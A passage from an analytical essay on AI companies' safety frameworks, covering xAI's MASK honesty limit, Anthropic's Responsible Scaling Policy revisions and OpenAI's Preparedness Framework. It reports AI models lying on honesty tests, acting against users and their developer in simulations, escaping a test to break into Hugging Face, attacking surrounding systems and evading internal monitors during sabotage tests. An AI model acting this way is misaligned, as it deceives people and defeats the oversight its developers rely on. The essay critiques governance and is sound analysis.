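A model could lie on 499 of the 1,000 public questions and still meet xAI's limit. It would not have to answer the other 501 truthfully, because evasive answers do not count as lies. The critic pointed out that an older model, Grok 2, lied on 63% of questions, evaded or had no clear belief on 23%, and was honest on 14%.

The formula also favours confused models. A model with no consistent belief about a fact cannot be caught contradicting it, but the question still counts in the total. If *b* is the share of questions on which a model has a consistent belief, and *c* is the share of those on which it contradicts that belief, then

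dishonesty rate = *b* × *c*

A model with consistent beliefs on 60% of the questions could lie on 75% of those, score 45% and pass. A model with consistent beliefs on 95% of the questions that lied on 55% of those would score 52% and fail, even though it lies less often when it knows the truth.

The pass mark was also easy for models of the time to meet. Five months before xAI adopted it, Ren and colleagues had published scores for ten leading models, and eight were below the 50% limit. The lowest was Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 26.6%. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated the same day as the August framework, reported 43% for Grok 4. The model therefore already met the limit, though that does not prove xAI chose the number to fit.

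### A breach and some better scores

Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a rate of 71.9% for a new coding model, which the company released anyway. xAI said the result did not "currently pose serious concerns" because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. It also argued that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous fields and that its overall risk was low.

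The framework had no exception for coding models or weaker models, so xAI had in effect added a condition after seeing the score, though those arguments may be sensible for one model. The exception also fits poorly with the aim of preventing loss of control, because a coding model edits files and runs programs with less supervision than a chatbot. If dishonesty does make loss of control more likely, it should matter at least as much in a coding model. xAI suggested that its safety training might partly explain the high score, because it had taught the model to answer every request that showed no clear intent to do something prohibited. Training intended to reduce misuse may therefore have worsened the model's score on a measure xAI adopted to prevent loss of control.

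Later scores were lower, but the conditions of the test changed from one model to the next.

| Model | Dishonesty rate | Condition of the test | Result against the 50% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | Model instructed to be honest | Passed |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | Same method as for Grok 4 | Failed |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% | Model reasons before it answers | Passed |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% | Model answers directly | Failed |
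| Grok 4.20 | 27% | Modified set of questions | Passed |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.9% | Obvious role-play no longer counts as lying | No published limit |

The figures for Grok 4 Fast come from Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page in its catalogue of AI models. The same model could pass or fail depending on a setting the framework did not mention.

Grok 4.20 shows how a score can improve without progress toward the aim. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (xAI, 2026) suggests that better instruction-following may have made the model more honest than Grok 4. In another test, xAI gave the model standing instructions that encouraged misuse, and violations rose to 32%, from 16% for Grok 4. xAI attributed that result to better instruction-following too. If both explanations are right, the same trait made the model look more honest and made it easier for a malicious customer to direct. The honesty comparison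 is also uncertain, because the score xAI reported for Grok 4 is the same 43% it had published before it modified the questions.

Ren and colleagues had already shown that instructions can easily change the score. Adding a sentence that told the model to be honest raised honesty by 12.2 percentage points for one small model and 8.8 for another. A developer can usefully apply the same approach to make a product honest. But the critic expected a low score to mean less as a company worked to achieve it, an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. xAI trained Grok 4.1 to be honest and then measured the result with MASK, according to its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025).

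By April 2026 xAI had tests that were closer to its aim. It placed Grok 4.20 in simulated jobs and recorded how often the model acted against the people it worked for. The rate was 14% against users, down from 23% for Grok 4, and 4% against xAI, down from 12%. In 9% of cases the model mentioned that it might be in a test, and xAI acknowledged that the model might have suspected this at other times without saying so. These results are directly relevant to whether people can control a model, but the only published limit for loss of control was still the one on MASK.

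### xAI's current policy

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, omits both the limit and MASK, and contains no other numerical threshold. xAI now plans to assess loss of control by testing behaviour, simulating deployments in closed environments and monitoring after release. It will proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable, and its final decision rests on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

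In some ways this policy is better. xAI defines loss of control, includes tests that could detect a model that resists its operators, and recognises that a benchmark can be unreliable. But the public can no longer tell which result would stop a release, because xAI refers to "risk tiers" and thresholds without stating what they are. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice, whose terminology xAI uses, are asked to define measurable tiers, but they could do so in documents that only regulators see.

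In August 2026 the company, now named SpaceXAI, released another model. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* stated that the model scored below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry, but the framework contains no figures to compare with the scores. The company still reported honesty, using a version of MASK that no longer counts a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. That change is reasonable, since a model asked to act as a zoo's marketing assistant might treat the conversation as fiction. However, the new definition could account for most of the apparent fall in lying from 27% to 1.9%. SpaceXAI could settle the matter by publishing one model's scores under both definitions.

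An auditor comparing the December and June frameworks should record the missing limit as a loss unless xAI has explained the removal elsewhere. The loss to safety would be small, because the limit did so little. More information would be lost, since under the old policy anyone could look up the 71.9% figure and see that the company had not met its own limit.

### Anthropic's late tests and missing buffer

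Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the web page on which the company records changes to its framework, includes an October 2024 review of the framework's first year that lists four shortfalls. Anthropic finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. It replaced some placeholder tasks in its test of autonomy without updating the policy, although one reading of the text required an update. Some tests did not use basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one field, the tests were not designed to establish a safety margin called the 6x scaling buffer.

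The most important of these was the buffer, which was meant to ensure that a model that passed its tests would still be safe at six times the training effort. Anthropic's 2023 policy required new tests each time training effort grew fourfold, so with the buffer no dangerous ability could appear before the next test. Without it, a pass showed only that the current model was safe. Anthropic said it could not confidently predict that far ahead with its techniques and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It thought this posed minimal risk for the time being because abilities were improving smoothly.

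The three-day delay broke the rule but probably served the aim. Anthropic said the extra days had allowed better testing. An official who cared only about the deadline would have submitted worse results on time, a problem Merton would have recognised.

After a test ran three days late, an overrun of about 3%, Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. If someone discovered a better way to draw out a model's abilities the day after a test, Anthropic could now wait nearly six months before the next scheduled one. The separate trigger for a fourfold increase in training effort remained, which limits the danger. Still, the case for a slightly longer deadline, such as four months, which would have covered the delay, is much stronger than the case for doubling it.

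Anthropic announced these changes and gave its reasons, so they meet part of the test for a legitimate revision. It is less clear whether another measure serves the original purpose. Rough predictions replaced the buffer, and the company acknowledged that it might need quantitative ones later. It concluded from the year that its policy needed more flexibility and that it needed to track compliance better. More flexibility makes compliance harder to track, because the company needs definite requirements to check against.

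### A threshold that tests could no longer settle

Anthropic later had the opposite problem with a threshold that described something important but had no adequate test. In March 2025, it defined this threshold, AI R&D-4, as the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic had to write a case identifying the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them.

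On 10 February 2026 the company determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold. It added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

This difficulty arises as models improve. A company can build tests for some parts of a researcher's job, such as writing code and running experiments, but the job also includes choosing worthwhile questions and noticing when a result looks wrong. A model that fails the tests can't do the job, but once a model passes them, someone has to judge whether it can do the rest. Employees of the company make that judgement, and the company must do more if they decide that the model can.

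When Anthropic launched the previous model, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable, whether or not that model crossed the threshold. It published the report on Claude Opus 4.6 the same day. The commitment removed some of the pressure on the measure, because the company had to write the report even if it concluded, with some doubt, that a model had not crossed the threshold.

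Two weeks later, a rewritten policy dropped AI R&D-4. The threshold that followed it concerned AI that doubles the pace of progress. This could be read as doubling researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic had to clarify that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve. Researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power, so their productivity could double well before the rate of improvement does.

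### When a flawed measure beats none

A company could reply that every safety measure has faults and that an imperfect limit is better than relying on executives' good intentions. The English hospitals support this reply, because patients did wait less, and no government could have achieved that by asking hospitals to do their best. Even xAI's limit had some value, because it let outsiders identify a breach within days.

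How much a measure helps depends on how differently safe and dangerous models score on it. Suppose Larkfield, the invented AI company, believes there is a 10% chance that its next model would resist shutdown. It has a weak test that safe models pass 95% of the time and dangerous ones pass 90% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous is

(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 9.5%

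The pass has told Larkfield almost nothing. If dangerous models passed only 20% of the time, the same calculation would give about 2.3%.

The value of the weak test then depends on what Larkfield would do without it. If the company would release the model anyway, the test catches one dangerous model in ten and has little downside. If the company would otherwise keep the model in a closed trial until it had better evidence, a pass could do harm, because managers would give up that caution for a reduction in risk of half a percentage point.

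A company can keep most of the benefit if a fail stops the release and a pass only allows the release committee to consider the rest of the evidence. Under that rule, xAI would have held back Grok Code Fast 1 at 71.9%, and Grok 4's 43% alone would not have been enough to release it.

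## Ambiguous wording that narrows a duty when it falls due

xAI's honesty limit had one advantage over most safety commitments, which is that anyone could see 71.9% was above 50%. Companies write most of their commitments in words such as "large-scale" and "sufficient", and people can disagree about whether those words apply to a particular model. Often nobody notices the disagreement until the duty falls due. By then a product is waiting, and the company that has to do the work also decides what the words mean.

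### Why vague policies win support

*Synthesizing the Implementation Literature* (1995), by the political scientist Richard Matland, explains why ambiguity is common in public policy. People with different aims have to agree on a text, and the more precisely it states a goal, the more of them find something to oppose. Vague wording lets each side support the policy based on its own reading of it. The people who carry out the policy then have to decide what the wording left open.

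Suppose Larkfield, the invented AI company, adopts a rule that a dangerous model needs special monitoring before "wide internal use". The head of security takes "wide" to mean 50 employees and the head of research takes it to mean 2,000, so both sign. Six months later, the research department wants to give a model to 400 employees. The two managers never agreed on whether 400 counts as wide, so whoever runs the rollout decides, and that person probably works for the head of research.

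Matland sorted policies by how ambiguous their goals or methods are and by how much the people involved disagree. He named each combination and identified a different deciding factor for each.

| | Low conflict | High conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear policy** | *Administrative*: success depends on resources, as in the eradication of smallpox | *Political*: success depends on power, as in the busing of US pupils to desegregate schools |
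| **Ambiguous policy** | *Experimental*: results depend on local conditions and on who takes part, as in the US preschool programme Head Start | *Symbolic*: the strongest local coalition decides, as in the community action agencies of the US War on Poverty |

Matland thought policymakers were sometimes right to leave a policy ambiguous. Where conflict is low, ambiguity lets people try different methods and learn from them, while demanding precision can cause conflict or commit them to the wrong method. This is a fair defence of some vague AI commitments, since good tests for several dangerous abilities do not yet exist.

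The defence is weaker when the people interpreting a rule would also bear its cost. An AI company that must add safeguards before its researchers can use a new model loses time and computing power, so conflict is likely. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group settles doubts about whether the framework covers a model and recommends safeguards. The company's leadership (the chief executive or a designee) appoints the group's members, makes the final decisions and can act without the group. A board committee can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them. In Matland's terms, the leadership is fairly clearly the strongest coalition.

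### The misalignment clause

OpenAI's framework has a table of the threshold, risk and safeguards for each dangerous ability. A model reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI requires protection against misalignment, to the High standard in Appendix C.2, for "large-scale internal deployment" of such a model.

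A misaligned model pursues ends its developers did not intend. OpenAI worried that a model with strong hacking skills could get past the restrictions and monitoring the company uses to control it. If that happened inside OpenAI, the company might lose track of its other risks too.

The safeguard has no condition about autonomy, but the description of this risk in the next column begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". OpenAI defines that capability as carrying out, without human direction, a long series of actions sufficient to cause a harm such as a serious cyberattack. It is unclear whether the opening phrase limits the duty or only explains why the duty exists.

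*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review from April 2025, pointed out the ambiguity ten months before it mattered for any model. The review concluded that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards, but added in a note that OpenAI might require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for the launch, described it as the first model OpenAI was treating as High in cybersecurity. It was also the first to pass the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests, which OpenAI considered necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had High capability, but applied the rating as a precaution because it could not rule this out.

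OpenAI put safeguards in place against misuse by customers but did not treat the misalignment safeguards as mandatory. In a note near the end of the report, it said it had recently realised that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that every model with High cyber capability needed misalignment safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only when a model also had long-range autonomy, and would make this clearer in future versions.

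The table sets out how each reading fits the text of the framework.

| Passage | If High cyber capability is enough | If long-range autonomy is also necessary |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguard for large-scale internal deployment | The duty has no further condition | The duty depends on the risk in the next column |
| "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, in the description of the risk | The phrase explains the purpose of the duty | The phrase limits the duty |
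| A separate entry on long-range autonomy, with a misalignment report as a "potential response" if the model also reaches High or Critical in any tracked field | The entry extends the duty to other fields, such as biology | The entry confirms that both abilities are necessary |
| Appendix C.2, where lack of autonomy is one way to show that the risk is low enough | A company can use this evidence to meet the duty | The evidence has almost no use, since the duty never applies to such a model |

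The last row is the best textual argument against OpenAI's position. If a model without autonomy were exempt, OpenAI would have had no reason to list lack of autonomy as one way to satisfy the requirement. The entry also can't easily be explained as written for another field, because High cyber capability is the only High threshold whose safeguards include protection against misalignment. OpenAI's best support is the third row, which pairs autonomy with a High or Critical rating. On balance the text favours the broader duty, but OpenAI was right that it is ambiguous.

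Under either reading, OpenAI could deploy a model that plainly could not act alone. But under the broader reading, it would need a Safeguards Report with evidence that the model lacked autonomy or that other protections were adequate, and the Safety Advisory Group would have to assess the report. Under OpenAI's reading, the company can skip the report once it concludes that the model lacks autonomy.

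OpenAI would have struggled to write an adequate Safeguards Report. It had no robust test or threshold for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests how well a model completes tasks on a computer's command line. It had been monitoring internal use for five months, but this monitoring happened after the fact and, by OpenAI's own account, did not prevent harm in the way the report would require.

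The other evidence on autonomy was mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, up from 53% for its predecessor, which OpenAI took as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". A US government testing centre saw it make progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours. But it solved none of the multi-stage challenges in one outside test, and OpenAI's monitoring suggested that it was rarely misaligned. Apollo Research, another outside tester, found it better than earlier models at sabotaging AI research when told to. Apollo's tests were short and simple, but it warned that such gains could weaken any safety argument based mainly on what a model cannot do.

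OpenAI also handled uncertainty in two different ways. It applied the High rating for hacking ability because it could not rule the capability out, but it did not apply the extra duty for autonomy because the model had not demonstrated the capability. Suppose Larkfield thinks there is a 30% chance that its model can work alone for days. Larkfield must add the safeguards if the duty applies unless the chance is below 5%, but not if the duty applies only when the chance is above 90%. The two rules give different results on the same evidence for any estimate between 5% and 90%.

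A company that cannot yet define a capability precisely can still decide in advance how to treat doubtful cases. OpenAI could have promised to write a misalignment report for every model with High cyber capability, even if the report's only argument was that the model lacked autonomy. OpenAI would not have needed a better test to follow that rule, and it would have had to state how weak its existing test was before relying on the result.

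### The complaint to California

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that the release broke SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. OpenAI could have done so, since the law lets companies change their frameworks.

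OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" with the law. A spokesperson said the model had gone through the full testing and governance process, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the results of the proxy tests. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the text did not look ambiguous to him. Calvin's claim goes too far, given the review of April 2025, but that review also makes it harder to argue that nobody could have spotted the problem before the launch.

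California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. When Nolan wrote about the dispute again in July, she reported no ruling or penalty. A court could still decide which reading is correct, but SB 53 may be poorly suited to cases like this one. It excuses inaccurate statements about compliance if they are reasonable and made in good faith, and ambiguous wording makes that defence easier.

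The later documents either follow OpenAI's reading or do not address the question. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026 and names as its framework under the California law, has no equivalent clause. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explained that the *Preparedness Framework* required internal safeguards for a new model because of its "cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously". By then, OpenAI was applying the duty with both conditions attached.

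### "All severity levels"

Two OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High in cybersecurity, and the other was a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. Critics asked whether either had reached Critical, the highest level in the framework.

A model can reach Critical for cybersecurity in two ways. It can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits "of all severity levels" for them. Or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

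In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that a plain reading put the models over the threshold. But he acknowledged that the first condition left OpenAI room to disagree, because it might require the models to exploit a more serious class of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system.

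Security specialists often grade flaws as low, medium, high or critical, but OpenAI's framework does not name a scale. Taken literally, "all" means that a model that exploits dozens of high-severity flaws would not qualify until it had also exploited flaws of every other grade. A single real attack could rarely meet this condition, because it involves a few flaws in a few systems. To show that a model met it, OpenAI would need a broad set of tests, which it chooses and runs itself. The critics therefore had a better case under the second condition, which one attack could satisfy, though they would still have to show that the strategy was new, the target was well defended and the goal was general.

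OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the Critical threshold. On 7 August it said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and on 1 September it described another model, Astra, as the first it had designated Critical. This implies that OpenAI had not rated the unreleased model from the July incident as Critical, but the company did not explain how it had applied either condition to the attack.

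The incident also revived the dispute over misalignment safeguards. The two models had reportedly worked on their own for days, which seemed to meet OpenAI's extra condition, so Johnston asked where the safeguards were. The framework also leaves "large-scale internal deployment" undefined, so OpenAI could have replied that a test doesn't count as one. OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitoring had focused on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

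### "Halt further development"

Under OpenAI's framework, once a model reaches Critical, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards for that level. That wording alone would let OpenAI resume work once it had written the standards, even if it had not met them, but another part of the framework requires adequate safeguards during the development of any Critical model. OpenAI did not define "development" or say whether the halt begins when it suspects a model is Critical or when it confirms this.

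OpenAI had to apply this wording to its Astra model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet new security controls and let the rest continue. It also began monitoring all agentic uses of Astra, including in training and evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

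OpenAI had already paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, to secure its training systems after the Hugging Face incident. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI said its largest planned training run was still on hold while smaller runs and evaluations went ahead. It estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

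The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model on 3 September.

OpenAI slowed development considerably but did not halt it in the ordinary sense of the word. It could argue that the duty began only with the formal designation on 1 September, by which time it had set the new requirements. That is hard to reconcile with its conduct in February, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High only because it could not rule out High capability. It could also argue that the controls announced on 7 August were the standards the framework called for, so only work that failed to meet them had to stop. In its announcements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September, OpenAI made neither argument and did not mention the instruction to halt.

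OpenAI had also said in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI designated Astra under the existing thresholds, which included the words "all severity levels". The company had not promised to update the framework first, but an earlier update could have settled what "halt" meant before it had a model to release.

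### Slowing down without a published limit

The 2025 framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI published no figure for what counts as sufficient at the Critical level. The company reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests modelled on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did.

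These are large improvements, but outsiders could not tell what result would have delayed the release further. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. Monitoring is one of the main protections against a misaligned model, so this finding is relevant to whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI weighed it against Astra's better behaviour in ordinary tests and released the model.

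The earlier pauses were still expensive. OpenAI said on 18 August that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". People there could evidently slow its work on safety grounds, but the 2025 framework sets no pass mark for alignment, and outsiders could not have used it to predict when the largest training run would restart.

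## Commitments rewritten before they bind

A company can argue about the meaning of an unclear commitment when it comes due, or change the wording beforehand so that there is nothing left to argue about. Anthropic keeps the old versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy online, so readers can follow one promise across versions and compare the date of each change with the date when the promise would have begun to constrain the company.

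### One promise in three versions

The table compares matching passages. Levels 3 and 4 are Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. RAND, a US research institute, has defined five security levels, the fourth of which, SL4, would protect a model's weights against theft by a state.

| Subject | September 2023 | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards keep the risk acceptable | A duty to delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
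| Careless competitors | Looser rules only in an "extreme emergency" | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| State attackers | At level 3, states "cannot steal them without significant expense" | Level 3 excludes states that specifically target Anthropic, and level 4 would cover them | "roughly in line with RAND SL4", as a recommendation to the industry |

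The main promise looks stable until 2026, but its exception changed much earlier. In 2023, Anthropic said it could imagine loosening its rules if, for example, a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to stop it. It would first consult governments and make its case in public as far as possible. In a footnote, Anthropic ruled out ordinary competition as an excuse, saying that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

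Version 2 relaxed the conditions under which Anthropic could weaken its safeguards. Another developer only had to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic could then weaken its own safeguards on the grounds that its contribution to the total risk would be small. It would still have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act, but it no longer promised to consult governments first. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces this broadening to the second version. The policy's changelog does not include it among the eleven notable changes it describes for October 2024.

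Anthropic also narrowed its commitment to prepare for a pause in training. In 2023 it promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause". By May 2025 it promised to write and rehearse procedures for a pause and to warn staff that one might happen, but it no longer mentioned finances. A company that needs revenue from its next model to pay for computing power can't stop for long, however good its procedures are. The changelog records only that Anthropic made a number of changes to its procedural commitments.

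### Two changes in the spring of 2025

Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, because it could no longer determine from its tests whether a model had passed the threshold. In the weeks before, it had loosened two related commitments.

The first was the promise to define the level 4 evaluations before training a level 3 model, so that the next rules would exist before anyone needed them. Anthropic dropped this promise on 31 March 2025, explaining that dangerous abilities do not develop in neat levels. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It also added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes and split its threshold for AI research in two. These additions partly replaced the original promise, but Anthropic never clearly defined the level 4 safeguards, saying only that it planned to add more information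 later.

The second change was to a footnote about employees. The level 3 security standard is supposed to stop various groups, including Anthropic's own staff, from stealing model weights. Until 14 May 2025, it excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote excluded all "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders", and Anthropic defined "sophisticated" by access rather than skill, so the term covers anyone who has standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard still applied to other employees, but not to the people best placed to take the weights. Anthropic put the standard into effect later that month.

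Anthropic reasoned that the main biological danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the filters) was more likely than theft to cause this, and that few employees could steal the weights. Having few such employees makes theft less likely but no less harmful, because even one who posted the weights online would give everyone an unguarded model.

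Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the original idea and later led the 2026 rewrite at Anthropic, gives a more practical reason. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that some colleagues believed the standard had to stop even skilled staff with authorised access, which would have been unrealistic in the time available. Both reasons may be true, but the changelog doesn't mention Karnofsky's.

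In the same footnote, Anthropic said it was "committed to further enhancing these protections" as it prepared for higher levels. In February 2026, it replaced a duty that had once covered authorised staff with a recommendation that the whole industry protect against insiders with full access. Anthropic kept a plan to log its own critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour.

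### What version 3.0 removed, moved and added

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Its central table has one column for what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and another for what it thinks every leading developer should do. Compared with the policy of May 2025, it no longer contains:

- the promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards
- the safety levels beyond the current one
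- the AI R&D-4 threshold and the written case that went with it
- radiological and nuclear weapons, and the hacking abilities that Anthropic had been keeping under assessment
- an undertaking to tell the US government when a model needed more than level 2 safeguards.

Anthropic moved security against state attackers to the industry column but kept its level 3 protections as its own commitment. Williams and Freund stress that the company did not lower any safeguard already in place.

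The main additions are Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its public models and any internal model that poses significant extra risk. It also maintains the Roadmap, a list of dated but non-binding goals. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks other developers create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. An outside reviewer must examine a Risk Report if it covers a model above the remaining AI research threshold and the public version leaves out important information.

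AI R&D-4 required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" showing that the risks from misaligned models were acceptable. In version 3.0, Anthropic instead recommends that the industry make a strong argument that AI systems will not carry out catastrophic sabotage. Anthropic itself will describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk. It expects to meet the recommendation but does not guarantee that it will.

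An affirmative case fails if the risk is too high, but Anthropic can write a good Risk Report even if it concludes that the risk is high. One advantage of the new arrangement is that Anthropic must report on its public models without first deciding whether any of them has crossed a disputed threshold.

Anthropic also made new commitments that depend on its competitors. It will delay development if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with comparable models can make such an argument, it will also delay until its own safeguards are as good. If a single competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

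Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the default. Anthropic used to promise strong safeguards and could lower them if a rival was careless. It now promises weaker ones and will raise them if all its rivals are careful or it is well ahead. The two rules differ most when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, which it expects to happen often. Suppose Larkfield, the invented AI company, has four rivals, all of them careful, and an 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each one independently. It will have strong evidence about all four only 41% of the time (0.8^4). The other 59% of the time, the new rule doesn't require it to delay, even though all four rivals are careful.

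### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company remained free to pause even when no commitment required it. In 2023 Anthropic had written "we commit to pause", but the current text says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Version 3.2 strengthened outside control by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers.

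Version 3.3, in May, raised one requirement of the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons and lowered another. A model now has to stand in for scarce world-class experts, whereas significantly helping a team used to be enough. But the weapons need only be capable of harm comparable to that of COVID-19, rather than far beyond it.

The latest version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction in a public Risk Report. However, Anthropic now guarantees the complete report to at least 200 employees, instead of to all staff with regular clearance as it had promised before. The rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said that some information was too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew. As a result, fewer people can notice if a public report omits something important.

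### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 is that the total risk depends on every developer. If careful companies paused while others carried on, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic gave other reasons in its announcement. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. A longer laboratory trial takes so much time that more powerful models are available before it ends. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but unclear results make a weak case for action. It also thought some higher safeguards might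 be impossible for one company to achieve, and quoted as an example RAND's judgement that SL5, the level above SL4, is "currently not possible".

Karnofsky adds that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit what its models could do. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have to stop or slow down alone. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", but he did not believe that Anthropic had made any unreasonable decision as a result.

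Karnofsky also defends the timing. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. If the company had waited until it reached them to change the policy, other developers might have learned that they could scrap a safety commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. On this view, rewriting a commitment before it binds is more honest than keeping it for show.

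### GovAI's view and the critics

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later viewed it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three choices: keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind; keep the promise but use the promise's exception, which would tempt Anthropic to understate the risk it was adding; or drop the promise openly and offer more information in return. They preferred the third. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

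They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have alarmed the public in a way that a report cannot. They also worried that other companies would weaken their commitments without adding Risk Reports or roadmaps, and noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

Some critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was firmer than it was. Karnofsky agrees that it was easy to get that impression and writes that "Anthropic is responsible for that". One commenter on his post had expected the company to weaken its commitments and objected more to its leaders' attitude to regulation, calling it shirking responsibility. Williams and Freund make a similar point more gently, arguing that if only regulation can solve a collective-action problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder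 for regulation.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for AI legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". Nine months earlier, Anthropic had removed its own general requirement to hold models back in such cases.

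### Which changes the reasons explain

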